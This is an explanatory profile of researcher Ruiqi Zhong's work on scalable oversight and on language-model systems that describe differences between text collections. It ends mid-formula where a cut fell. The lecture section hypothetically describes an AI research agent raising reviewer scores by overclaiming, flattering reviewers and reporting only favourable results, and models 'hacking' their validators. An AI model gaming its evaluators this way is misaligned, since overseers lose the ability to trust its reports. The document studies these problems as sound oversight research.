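# Ruiqi Zhong on using language models to explain data and help people oversee AI

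## Ruiqi Zhong's career and his case for scalable oversight

Ruiqi Zhong is an AI researcher who works on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of his research follows two lines. In one, a language model reads samples from a large collection of text and proposes plain-language descriptions of what is in it, and a further step tests each description against the data. The other is *scalable oversight*, the study of how people can judge an AI system's output when the task is too hard for them to judge unaided. Nearly all his papers are joint work, but he has also argued for scalable oversight on his own, in an essay and several talks.

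Zhong finished his undergraduate degree in 2019 at Columbia University, where he worked with Kathleen McKeown on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2025, advised by Jacob Steinhardt and Dan Klein. During his PhD, he worked with Jason Eisner at Semantic Machines, a Microsoft group, and worked part-time at Anthropic on automated red teaming, which uses software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. By June 2026, he described himself on X as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines Lab. In *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, the company says it wants AI that "extends human will and judgment", though the statement does not mention Zhong.

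### Early work

A text-to-SQL model translates an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two SQL queries can look different and still mean the same thing, so Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, judged queries by what they return. They generated many random databases, kept a small set that exercised most of the reference query's code, and checked whether the model's query and the reference query returned the same results on that set. The method made no errors on the 100 examples they checked by hand. A year later, Zhong, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Language Models for Zero-shot Learning*, introduced meta-tuning. They recast 43 classification datasets as yes/no questions ("Does the user like this movie?") and trained models to answer them, so that the models could apply descriptions that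 were not in their training data. The biography printed with Zhong's 2025 talks calls him the developer of "the earliest prototype of instruction-tuning", the now standard practice of training models to follow written instructions. The paper covers only classification, so "prototype" is the right word. Also in 2021, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, compared large and small models on individual examples instead of by average score.

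Zhong's other early and side projects include a way of turning pseudocode into code, in-context tuning (training a model to learn from examples in its prompt), the code-filling model *InCoder*, context distillation, and a study of how attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input) develops in training. As an undergraduate, Zhong worked on making attention a faithful guide to a model's reasons, and on bias in classifiers of social-media posts by gang-involved youth. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* that a leading model often predicted aggression from words like "a" and "on".

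### What Zhong means by alignment

In 2021 Zhong moved to scalable oversight, which he treats as a part of AI alignment. In his essay *Explaining AI Alignment as an NLPer*, dated May 2023, he tried to explain the move to colleagues who used "alignment" for anything from preventing an AI takeover to collecting human ratings. He starts from a common definition, controlling AI systems so that they fulfil the designer's intended goal, and finds it too broad. Almost all AI research would count as alignment under that definition, since even a sentiment classifier that marks "I like the product" as negative fails to do what its designer intended. He therefore excludes everything that merely makes a system more capable. The resulting definition does not assume that AI systems pursue goals or have human-level intelligence. Zhong chose it for that reason, though he says he also accepts definitions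 that refer to an AI's goals.

Zhong includes skill at persuading people among the capabilities to be subtracted, so a model that learns to win higher scores from its raters by sounding more convincing has become more capable but no better aligned. Oversight methods are harder to separate from capability gains, because people who can label difficult data correctly also produce better training data and so better models. Zhong sees this as an advantage of the methods. His subtraction is more useful for describing a researcher's aim than for classifying results.

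Two problems remain. The first, which Zhong calls *specification*, is working out what an AI system should aim for when users want different things and disagree about values. A lawyer working on AI regulation and a journalist covering French celebrities should get different news recommendations, and developers cannot know in advance what either of them wants. The second is *oversight*, or judging whether the output is any good. One obstacle to oversight is cost. To evaluate a web app that uses graphics chips to speed up a fairness algorithm from a research paper, a company would need someone expert in web development, fair machine learning and parallel programming. Evaluators also make mistakes. Zhong gives the example of the halo effect, in which a confident, professional manner leads people to believe the content.

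### How training on ratings goes wrong

Zhong builds his argument on those mistakes in *Scalable Oversight for Advanced AI System*, a lecture he gave to a university class. The slides are undated, but the lecture is probably from spring 2024. Its most recent example is Sora, OpenAI's video generator from February 2024, and it seems to belong to Yu's *COMP 3361 Natural Language Processing* (2024), a University of Hong Kong course that ran that spring.

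Zhong begins with the example of a model that writes a short poem about a neural network. A human rater thinks the poem looks good and gives it ten out of ten, and training adjusts the model to do whatever raises the rating. This is usually done with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People score or compare a model's answers, a second model typically learns to predict their judgements, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model so that its answers score higher. The process uses ratings as a substitute for quality, which it doesn't measure directly. This does little harm when the model is writing a poem.

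It does more harm when the product is research. Suppose a company builds an AI research agent and rewards it with the scores that reviewers give its papers. The agent could raise its scores by doing better science, but also by making the plots fancier, adding useless proofs, citing the reviewers' own papers and praising them highly, overclaiming, or trying many settings and reporting only the flattering one. Reviewers would catch much of this if they went through the code, ran a study with human participants or reproduced the result in another set-up. But these checks take far longer than reading a paper, and in this example the reviewers base their scores on reading. Zhong calls the gap between what looks good to the reviewers and what is good *misalignment*.

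He finds the same gap in recommender systems, which optimise for engagement when their users would prefer to be happy, and in chatbots that state wrong answers confidently or agree with a user's politics because people rate such answers highly. The gap predates AI. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it, and Zhong applies it to school tests, citation counts and the internal messages employees write to show their impact. He uses these cases as illustrations and gives no figures in the lecture on how often or how badly any of them goes wrong.

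For the rest of the lecture, Zhong narrows the subject to tasks that have a correct answer which people may fail to recognise because they lack expertise or time, are biased, or find the problem too hard. He defines scalable oversight as helping people oversee whether an AI system is doing the correct thing, where "scalable" means that the help keeps working as tasks get harder. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead defines it by the strength of the system, as the supervision of systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The two definitions largely overlap in practice, since people mostly need help where the system is more capable than they are.

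Zhong's argument depends most on his claim that the risk grows as models get stronger. Goodhart's law alone does not establish this, because a stronger model is also better at the real task, which makes honest work an easier way to get a high score, and it can help its raters look for errors. In the essay, Zhong gives two reasons for expecting the risk to grow anyway: human evaluators do not improve as fast as models, and a more capable model will probably learn more features that mislead people and use them to get higher ratings. Experiments are needed to test whether models' ability to mislead grows faster than people's ability to check their work, with whatever help they have. The lecture includes no experiments on this question, but Zhong later co-authored one.

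### Sandwiching

The lecture describes three ways AI can help people judge its output. In *self-critique*, the model criticises its own answer, for instance by pointing out what its summary of a long article leaves out, which a rater might not notice. *Decomposition* breaks a job into parts that a person can check. A book summary is hard to judge without reading the book, so the model summarises paragraphs, then chapters, then the whole. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposite answers and a human judge decides from the transcript. In Zhong's example, one debater recommends a holiday in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The Alaska side objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the Bali side replies that the expedited service takes two weeks, and the Alaska side switches to Hawaii. The judge rules against the Alaska side because it could not keep up its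 own argument. The judge can decide this while knowing very little about passports, which is the method's appeal, though the example assumes that the better answer is easier to defend.

Anyone who invents such a method then has to show that it works, and this is awkward. If nobody knows the right answer, nobody can tell whether the method brought people closer to it. *Sandwiching* gets round the difficulty by testing on tasks where experts do know the answer and pretending, for the length of the experiment, that they are not available. The AI sits between the experts and the non-experts, hence the name. With accuracy measured against the experts' answers, Zhong requires

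expert > AI > non-expert

and counts an oversight method as a success if

non-expert with AI > AI alone, and non-expert with AI > non-expert alone.

A non-expert who copied every answer from the AI would beat an unaided non-expert. Beating the AI alone is harder, because the person must catch some of its errors.

Bowman and colleagues ran such a test with one of the simplest methods available. People who chatted with an unreliable language-model assistant did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. Anthropic, which published the work, presents it as a proof of concept for tasks on which specialists succeed but unaided people and current AI systems fail. The result shows that researchers can study oversight before any system surpasses the experts. It cannot show that a method that passes the test will still work when there are no expert answers to check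 it against, which is the situation Zhong's argument concerns. In the example Zhong works through in his lecture, people who cannot program pick out the correct database query by looking at what each candidate returns, but this example also depends on a standard that experts supply.

### Why work on it, and how soon it matters

Zhong ends the lecture by encouraging students to work on the problem, which he calls neglected, tractable and important. He says few people were working on it, so students need not worry as much about being scooped. He cites the methods he has just described as evidence that progress is possible. He considers the problem important because he expects more surprises like those of the previous decade, and thinks the outcome will be great if people can control powerful systems well and catastrophic if they cannot. He compares this to nuclear fusion, which he calls easy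 to set off and hard to control.

In the essay, Zhong also offers two hypotheses about why academics in particular should work on alignment. The first is that companies win on benchmarks with a single score because they have more data and computing power, but alignment researchers are still arguing over what to measure, and academics can contribute to that argument without a data centre. The second is that academics can act as an independent check on companies, which have an incentive to pursue profit even when their own researchers care about the public good.

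In the lecture, Zhong shows a series of slides that goes from the image classifier AlexNet, which he dates to 2010 (it appeared in 2012), through the game-playing program AlphaZero and GPT-3 to Sora, and then to "2050, Superintelligence?". Under that heading he lists running a company, automating AI research, developing quantum computers, controlling nuclear fusion and curing cancer. He adds that people are not yet prepared to oversee AI systems that do such things.

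The year on the slide is probably not Zhong's own forecast. In 2023 he had already guessed, "with a high probability", that industry could automate the most capable human experts on 90% of cognitive tasks within ten years, without any new fundamental idea from academia. He granted that this sounded insane. This guess explains his choice of subject better than the slide does. If companies were going to make AI capable whatever he did, he preferred to work on aligning systems that he assumed would already be capable. He also concluded that some AI researchers would spend much of their time reviewing research reports written by AI, which would put them in the same position as the reviewers in his lecture.

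### Where the two lines meet

Zhong does not mention the other half of his research, the automatic description of data, in the lecture. He had connected the two halves in an earlier talk, *Getting AI to Do Things I Can’t*, which USC/ISI, a research institute of the University of Southern California, scheduled for 30 March 2023. In that talk he presented two examples of controlling AI where people struggle to establish the truth themselves. One was having non-programmers label database queries, and the other was searching large text collections for patterns and explaining them in ordinary language. He said that in both cases the tools let people scrutinise the AI's behaviour with little effort.

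Zhong (2025) gave a talk titled *Building Expert-Level Language Models from Decomposed Weak Validations* at Princeton in March and to the University of Toronto in April. He worries that a model may learn to "hack" whoever validates its work. His general remedy is to split a hard validation into weaker ones that a person or a language model can manage. For example, developers cannot easily tell whether a complicated program is free of bugs, but they can check the values it returns. Similarly, nobody can keep a whole dataset in mind to judge a claimed discovery about it, but a reader can say whether the claim fits a single sample.

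The two cases differ in how much the small checks prove. A program that returns the right values on a few inputs may still fail on others, so the checks support the conclusion without settling it. Whether one collection of texts mentions paranoia more often than another is a matter of counting, so adding up judgements on single texts nearly settles it if the judgements are sound and the sample is large enough. The weak point is whoever makes those judgements, which is usually another language model because datasets are large. A person who relies on the discovery therefore relies on that model too.

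## Describing how two collections of text differ

A person who wants to know how two large collections of text differ usually has to read hundreds of samples from each. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used language models to do most of this work. Their system takes two collections and returns short descriptions, such as "is military-related", that fit one collection better than the other. The collections can be Twitter opinions from this year and last year, or the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. They can also be inputs that activate an artificial neuron and inputs that do not, in which case the description explains what the neuron responds to.

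### A search for a description

Call the two collections D0 and D1, and call a candidate description h. Take one text from each, x1 from D1 and x0 from D0. Then h(x1, x0) is 1 if people think the description fits x1 better than x0, and 0 otherwise. The authors define what people think as the majority vote of crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. The aim is to find the description with the highest *classification accuracy*:

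CA(h) = average of h(x1, x0) over random pairs, with x1 from D1 and x0 from D0

CA is the chance that someone who knows only the description would correctly pick which of two texts came from D1. A description unrelated to the difference scores about 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

As in most machine learning, the goal is to find whatever maximises a score, but here that is an English phrase, which causes two difficulties. Training usually improves a model by adjusting its numbers a little at a time, and a phrase can't be adjusted that way. Scoring even one phrase also takes many human judgements. Zhong and his coauthors therefore use one language model, the *proposer*, to suggest phrases, and a second, the *verifier*, to stand in for the human judges.

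### Proposer and verifier

The proposer is GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. It could take in only 2,048 tokens (word fragments), so the prompt contains just five texts from each collection, followed by "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1", which GPT-3 completes. The method cuts the completion off at the first comma or full stop, because GPT-3 often added a second claim about the other group, and the verifier can check only one claim at a time.

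Ten texts drawn at random may not show the difference, since the two collections can overlap. Zhong and his colleagues therefore first train a small classifier to guess which collection a text came from, and then favour the texts it classifies with the most confidence. They draw ten sets of samples from the most distinctive 5% of texts, ten from the most distinctive 20% and ten from all of them. Two completions for each set give 60 candidate descriptions.

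Some of these candidates fit the ten texts by accident, so the verifier tests the candidates on more of the data. The verifier is UnifiedQA, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It receives one text from each collection and a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" It answers again with the texts swapped, which cancels out any bias toward answering yes. A candidate scores 1 for a pair if the answers are yes and then no, 0 if they are no and then yes, and a half if both answers are the same. The system averages the scores over 400 random pairs and keeps the five best candidates. The sampling error of a score is at most about 0.025, so the ranking can distinguish a good description from a poor one but not from another good one.

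The method needs both the proposer and the verifier. The proposer comes up with a description but bases it on ten texts. The verifier only checks the description, and because it handles one pair at a time, it can work through as many pairs as the budget allows. This works because checking a description is easier than finding one.

Neither model had been trained for its job, and no suitable training data existed, so Zhong and his coauthors created some, starting with the descriptions. They thought of ten, had GPT-3 suggest more, and curated a list of 302, from "loves school" to "supports universal healthcare". GPT-3 then wrote texts to fit each description, such as "My advisor is really helpful and I learned a lot" for "loves school". Zhong and his coauthors banned words that would have made the match trivial, and three crowdworkers voted on whether each text fit its description. The non-matching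 examples were texts written for other descriptions. The proposer then learned to produce a description from five matching and five non-matching texts, and the verifier learned to pick which of two texts matched a description.

### Results on 54 classification tasks

The test used the 54 yes/no classification tasks from Zhong's earlier work on meta-tuning, where people had already described what the "yes" texts have in common. Each version of the system produced five descriptions per task. Zhong and his coauthors compared these with the human descriptions without knowing which version had produced each one, and counted only the best of the five for each task.

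| Version | Same meaning | Close | Share of 54 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned 13B proposer, no verifier | 4 | 0 | 7% |
| Untuned 13B proposer with verifier | 11 | 6 | 31% |
| Fine-tuned 13B proposer with verifier | 22 | 11 | 61% |
| Fine-tuned 175B proposer with verifier | 31 | 10 | 76% |

The verifier was fine-tuned wherever it appears in the table, so the rise from 31% to 61% comes from training the proposer. The paper does not systematically test a fine-tuned proposer without the verifier, and reports only that the verifier still removed candidates that were unrelated to the data or copied from the training list. A proposer that could only repeat the training descriptions got 10 of the 54 tasks right or nearly right, so memorising them does not explain the results.

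Counting the best of five descriptions overstates the system's performance, because a user has to work out which of the five is best. If only the top-ranked description counts, the best version of the system falls from 76% to 59%, and its description has the same meaning as a human one in just 13 tasks. The verifier is part of the cause, since it often failed to tell the two classes apart even when it was given the human descriptions.

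The test was too harsh in one respect, because some of the human descriptions were wrong. Several papers, including Zhong's own paper on meta-tuning, had used a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective sentences from objective ones. The system described the "subjective" class as "is a quote from a film review" and the "objective" class as "is a plot summary of a film". The 54-task test counted such answers as unrelated to the human description. But Zhong and his co-authors checked the 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ and found that the system's descriptions were literally true. The dataset consists of 5,000 snippets from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries on IMDb. A model can therefore do well on SUBJ by recognising film reviews, without understanding subjectivity.

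The system also found a shortcut in a popular dataset of spam text messages, reporting that the spam "has a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether a classifier relied on this shortcut, the authors took one that was 99% accurate on the dataset and gave it ten of their own messages about research, all containing links. It marked all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. They hoped such descriptions would help people oversee complicated machine-learning systems.

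### Adding a goal

A true description of how two collections differ may not be useful. If someone wants to know how the topics in the news changed between 2007 and 2008, "contains news from 2008" separates the two collections perfectly but doesn't answer their question. The 2022 system's input didn't include the user's goal, so Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added it in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* and called the new task D5. In their main example, the goal is to compare the side effects of two drugs, the collections are patients' reports on each drug, and a possible discovery is that patients on drug A more often "mention feelings of paranoia".

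The system works much as before. A newer version of GPT-3 reads the goal and up to 25 texts from each collection, and produces candidates until it has 60 different ones. The verifier, which this paper calls a validator, is Flan-T5, an open model from Google that Zhong and his coauthors fine-tuned on crowdworkers' ratings.

The measure of success changed, however. Instead of comparing two texts, a judge now looks at a single text x and decides whether the description is true of it. Three crowdworkers answer on a scale from "certainly no" (0) to "certainly yes" (1), and their average is T(h, x). The *validity* of a description is the difference between the two collections:

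V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

Suppose there are five reports on each drug and the description is "mentions feelings of paranoia". The reports on drug A score 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, which averages 0.5. The reports on drug B score 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which averages 0.1. Then V(h) = 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With so few reports, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

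The system runs a t-test on each candidate description, a standard check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. It discards every candidate with a p-value above 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce so large a gap more than once in a thousand times. The system uses only half of each collection, the exploration half, and people check its discoveries on the other half, the validation half, because a description may fit the texts it was based on but not new ones. The t-test uses the exploration half and the model's own judgements, so only the human check is independent.

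Scoring texts one at a time also limits what a description can include. When the system compared reviews of American Airlines and Delta, it proposed "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful". This will almost certainly fit the American Airlines reviews better, since only they are about that airline, so a useful description would leave out the airline's name. The researchers used GPT-3 to automatically remove comparisons such as "more likely to" from candidate descriptions, but had no reliable way to fix cases like this one.

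Validity does not measure whether a discovery serves the goal, so each discovery also gets a separate *relevance* rating from 0 to 2. Suppose a student wants to know what writing style makes an essay convincing. "Write in first person" gets 2 because it describes a style, "use the word 'I'" gets 1 because it only hints at one, and "argue for abortion" gets 0.

### Whether the goal helps

Zhong and his coauthors tested the effect of the goal in two ways. For SYND5, they generated 300 artificial problems with known answers. The two collections in each problem differ in the way the goal asks about and in a second way that serves as a distractor. With the validator checking its candidates, GPT-4 found the right difference in 27% of problems when it had the goal and 15% when it did not.

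The other test used OPEND5, a collection of 675 real problems with 4.4 million texts that took nine months to assemble. The problems range from airline reviews and political speeches to song lyrics and the errors of language models, and many have no known answer. For 100 of them, GPT-3 proposed two descriptions with the goal and two without. Three of the paper's authors then rated all 400 without knowing which were which. They gave a relevance above 0 to about 88% of the descriptions written with the goal and about 68% of the others. The paper's figure of 31% more often is relative, and the gap is about 20 percentage points. Including the goal raised the average relevance from 1.20 to 1.68. The raters agreed only moderately and were not experts in most of the fields, so these ratings show what a well-informed outsider would find relevant.

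### What the system discovered

The system produced 3,296 discoveries on OPEND5. Human checking is expensive, at about $1,500 for 21 discoveries, so Zhong and his coauthors checked only 21, chosen because they looked relevant, likely to be true and easy enough for crowdworkers to judge. Thirteen passed, after a correction that keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 10%. The other eight had passed the system's own much stricter filter. Some of those eight may be real differences that the human check missed, since it used fewer than 200 texts from each collection.

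One of the thirteen discoveries is that reviews of Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary mention "lack of legroom" more often than reviews of Air Canada itself (V = 0.16). Given one random review of each airline, a reader using this description would pick out the subsidiary's about 68% of the time. Another discovery compares two language models that classified statements as supporting or undermining a claim. Among the undermining statements, those that only the first model misclassified were more likely to use "language that is positive or uplifting" (V = 0.12). The authors suggest that the model took "undermining" to mean "negative in tone". An explanation like this can help someone overseeing a model predict which other inputs it will get wrong.

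In the human check, the validator's estimate of V was higher than the crowdworkers' for all thirteen discoveries, averaging 0.29 compared with their 0.12. For a group of poems the system described as using "vivid imagery and metaphors to convey a feeling", the validator's estimate was 0.45 and the crowdworkers' was 0.09. Some of the drop is normal, since the authors had picked promising results and then tested them on new texts. But a user who relied on the validator would have found real differences and, on average, thought them more than twice as large as they were.

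Crowdworkers also can't reliably judge text on every subject. Only a lawyer can reliably say whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable", and it takes medical training to judge whether a report of drug use mentions psychedelics. The thirteen discoveries exclude any that needed expert judges, so they give little evidence of how well the system would work in law or medicine.

### Correlation and bias

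Another of the thirteen discoveries is that women mention "children or family" more often than men do when describing happy moments (V = 0.08). Zhong and his coauthors point out that women may mention other people more often in general, so the difference doesn't establish that family matters more to women's relationships. The crowdworkers may also have been quicker to see family in activities they associate with women, which would build the stereotype into the measurement. It is easy to accept a description that matches existing beliefs without checking it, and the researchers warn that the system could amplify social biases in this way.

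V(h) cannot settle such questions because it compares only the two totals. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (Xu, Liu and Ai, 2026) gives an example from American politics, where talk of national parks helps predict a speaker's party, but only because some states have more public land than others. The paper's method lets the researcher name a background factor, such as the type of speech, and looks for differences within each group that factor defines. On two real datasets, experts rated the hypotheses that only this method found at 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 2.50 for those that only the standard method found. The comparison covered only five hypotheses from each method. The researcher also has to know which factor to name, and the result is still a correlation.

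### Improving the proposer

For D5, Zhong and his coauthors first considered training the proposer on descriptions written by people. They dropped the idea after a small trial on clusters of Wikipedia text, in which people found two to four valid differences between a pair of groups and GPT-3 found four to six. They relied instead on the principle that "it is easier to validate a discovery than to generate one". If that is true, a model can improve itself by proposing several descriptions, checking them and learning from the best.

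They tried this with Flan-T5 because they could not fine-tune the version of GPT-3 they were using. Each problem was to describe how four texts differ from four others. Flan-T5 proposed eight descriptions and scored them itself, and they trained it on the highest-scoring descriptions from 30,000 such problems. Training raised the average validity of its descriptions from 0.22 to 0.37 by its own scoring, and from 0.07 to 0.10 by the crowdworkers' scoring.

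The improvement in the descriptions was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the model's own score rose five times as much as the human score. Zhong's lecture on oversight describes the same problem with human raters. Choosing the highest of eight unreliable scores is enough to favour descriptions that the checker overrates, and nothing suggests that Flan-T5 had learned to deceive its checker. The model doing the checking has to be good at it, even though checking a description may be easier than finding one.

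More recent methods generate candidates without depending on a handful of texts. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that turns a language model's internal representation of a text into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept such as "mentions of dogs". *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* describes a version that selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, then has a language model put them into words. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, count how often each feature occurs in each collection and describe the ones with the largest gaps. They found larger differences than two methods in which a language model proposed the descriptions directly, and those methods cost two to eight times as much. They too used a language model to check that the differences were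 real.

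## Describing clusters, trends and model behaviour in words

Someone with a single large collection of text, such as ten thousand customer complaints, often wants to know what kinds of complaint it contains. The usual tool is *clustering*, which groups similar texts. The groups come without descriptions, so the user has to read samples and guess what the texts in each group have in common. Most clustering methods also group texts by topic, even if the user cares about tone or what went wrong.

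*Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions* (Wang, Shang and Zhong, 2023), led by Zihan Wang, was the first attempt to fix both problems with the proposer-verifier method. The user gives its system, GoalEx, a set of texts, a goal in ordinary English and the number of clusters wanted. GoalEx returns that many descriptions, each with the texts it fits.

### Choosing a set of descriptions

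GPT-3.5 takes the goal and a batch of texts and generates about eight descriptions at a time, until there are at least 30. A smaller model, Flan-T5, then checks whether each description is true of each text, with instructions to answer no when uncertain. D5 does something similar with two collections. The new step is choosing which descriptions to keep. This is needed because descriptions that are good individually can make a bad set. For example, two may cover the same texts while other texts have no description.

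Suppose the texts are five comments on machine-written summaries, to be sorted by what is wrong with each summary. The comments are invented, but the pattern of answers comes from an illustration in the paper.

| Comment | "omits a key detail" | "states something false" | "is too long" | "is badly organised" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | yes | no | no |
| b | yes | no | no | no |
| c | no | no | yes | yes |
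| d | no | no | yes | no |
| e | yes | no | no | yes |

Let m be the number of chosen descriptions that fit a comment, ideally 1. A comment that no description fits adds a penalty of 1, and a comment that more than one fits adds λ(m − 1), where λ is usually 0.5. If the user wants three clusters, choosing the first three descriptions gives a total penalty of 0, because exactly one fits each comment. Replacing "is too long" with "is badly organised" leaves comment d with no description (a penalty of 1) and gives comment e two (a penalty of 0.5), for a total of 1.5.

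Four candidates allow only four such sets, but there are almost six million ways to choose eight descriptions from 30. Wang and his coauthors therefore turn the choice into an *integer linear program*, a standard type of problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers (here 1 to keep a description and 0 to drop it) and every formula is a weighted sum. The penalty above isn't a weighted sum, because it has a bend at m = 1, so they give each text an extra variable a, which must be at least 1 − m and at least λ(m − 1). Minimising the sum of these variables makes each one equal to its text's penalty, and existing software can usually find a good solution.

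GoalEx did about as well as earlier methods at sorting texts by topic, and much better with most other goals. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of the right texts that a cluster includes with the share of its texts that belong there. When the goal was to sort *New York Times* articles by location, GoalEx scored 76 out of 100 and the best alternative scored 55. When the goal was to sort artificial texts by language, GoalEx scored 97. Instructor, an earlier method that was also given the goal, scored 25, which is no better than random. GoalEx did poorly at sorting by writing style, scoring 31, or 45 with stronger models.

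In a separate test on 12 realistic problems, crowdworkers saw a text with two descriptions, one from its own cluster and one from another. They picked the right one 80% of the time for GoalEx and 71% for Instructor. GoalEx had an advantage in this comparison because its clusters covered only 66% of the texts, while Instructor had to place all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that it may be better to leave a text out than to force it into an incoherent group. Even so, a user who reads only the descriptions won't learn what is in the other 34% of the texts.

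### Statistical models with predicates as parameters

GoalEx can only cluster data. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a more general method that also handles classification and change over time. According to the acknowledgements, Zhong designed the framework, the algorithm and all the experiments, and wrote the whole paper.

A statistical model describes data through its *parameters*, which are normally numbers. In this method some of the parameters are predicates, short descriptions that are true or false of a single text. The basic formula gives the probability of a text x:

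p(x) ∝ exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_Kφ_K(x))

Here φ₁(x) is 1 if a language model judges the first predicate to be true of x, and 0 if not. The weight w₁ sets how much more or less probable such texts are. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled to add up to 1 over all the texts in the dataset.

In the paper's example, "is in English" has weight −5 and "is sports-related" has weight 3. An English text about cooking has a total weight of −5, an English text about football −2, a French text about cooking 0, and a French text about football 3. If these four texts were the whole dataset, the French football text would have a probability of about 95%.

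The three kinds of model use the weights differently:

- **Clustering.** Each text belongs to one predicate, and a cluster spreads its probability evenly over all the texts its predicate fits. In a dataset of 2,000 texts, a predicate that fits 100 of them gives each a probability of 1/100. Texts that no predicate fits go into a background cluster, where each gets 1/2,000. The best predicates are therefore specific but still fit many texts.
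- **Change over time.** The weights shift gradually from one text to the next, with a penalty for sudden jumps.
- **Classification.** The model predicts a text's category from the yes/no answers. With one predicate and two categories, this becomes the search for a single difference between two collections.

The hard part, as in the 2022 system, is searching over English phrases. The method does this in three steps:

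1. It temporarily replaces each predicate with a list of numbers, and each yes/no answer with a score. The score measures how closely this list matches the text's *embedding*, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents the text's meaning. Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can then adjust the numbers until the model fits the data.
2. It sorts a sample of texts by score, shows them to a language model and asks what kind of text tends to score high. It keeps the five answers that agree best with the scores.
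3. It finds the predicate that contributes least to the fit and looks for a better one, by fitting new numbers and putting them into words again. It does this ten times.

In D5, the proposer had to spot a pattern in a few dozen texts. Here the numerical fit first finds the pattern in the whole dataset, and the language model only has to describe it in words.

### Tests with known answers

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on datasets where they already knew the right predicates. The table gives average F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

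| Method | Clustering | Change over time | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Without step 3 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Random candidates instead of the best five | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GoalEx | 0.62 | – | – |
| K-means | 0.65 | – | – |

Both the numerical fit and the refinement help, and the general method matches GoalEx on the task GoalEx was built for. It groups texts no better than K-means, a decades-old clustering method, but it also describes the groups in words, which K-means does not.

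The predicates are often only roughly right. GPT-4 scored each one against the correct predicate, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related meaning and 0 otherwise. The average score for clustering was 0.57. On a set of encyclopedia articles, for example, the method found "music" where the right answer was "artist". It also merged animals and plants into "a specific species of plant or animal".

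### Chatbot users, chatbots and images

Zhong and his coauthors then tried the method on data with no known answer. They sampled opening messages from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, and sorted them into six clusters, including writing screenplays, writing code and preparing prompts for image generators. An older method that describes topics by their most typical words labelled the image-prompt cluster "ar prompt description detailed". Some of their clusters overlapped, and some subcategories did not belong under their parent. Their method was also slow, since checking about 100 candidate predicates on 1,024 messages took about 100,000 calls to a language model.

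They also compared two chatbots, Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Opus, which had similar overall ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers. Users preferred Llama when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and Claude when it "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The site's maintainers had reached the same conclusion by hand. The result shows which answers users preferred, which were not necessarily the correct ones.

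Another experiment simulated a social platform that promotes the posts its users are most likely to enjoy. Liberal users left because they saw fewer posts they agreed with, so the platform promoted conservative posts even more. The method described the trend as more posts that express "patriotic sentiments" and fewer that ask the audience a question. Zhong had used recommender systems as an example of misalignment in his lecture. The method detected a shift in what one promoted, though only in an artificial simulation with a strong trend built in. For the real data, the researchers judged the descriptions by eye and did not measure how useful they were.

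The approach also works on images. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which Zhong co-authored, presents a system that first captions a sample of images. GPT-4 proposes differences based on the captions, and CLIP, a model that matches images with text, checks them on all the images. On the 50 hardest of 187 test pairs, the top description scored 61% on average, with half marks for partial matches. The system also compared ImageNet, a standard photo set for testing image classifiers, with a newer version on which classifiers did 11–14% worse for unclear reasons. It described the newer photos as "photos taken from Instagram". Dunlap and colleagues suggest this could partly explain the drop, since some of the newer photos date from the years when Instagram was growing fast.

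### Finding features first

Other researchers have since looked for ways to generate candidates that are more reliable and require less computation. *Explaining Datasets in Words* already used the whole dataset, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (2025) argues that the numerical features such methods rely on are often hard to interpret. Its method, HypotheSAEs, has a language model describe the features of a sparse autoencoder, which are easier to interpret. One pass through the autoencoder gives all the feature values for a text, whereas Zhong's method needs a separate language-model call for each combination of text and predicate.

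The paper also proves how much can be lost in the wording. Let S(Z) be the difference in average outcome between texts where a feature is active and texts where it is not, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts that do and do not fit the description. If the outcome lies between 0 and 1, then

S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ

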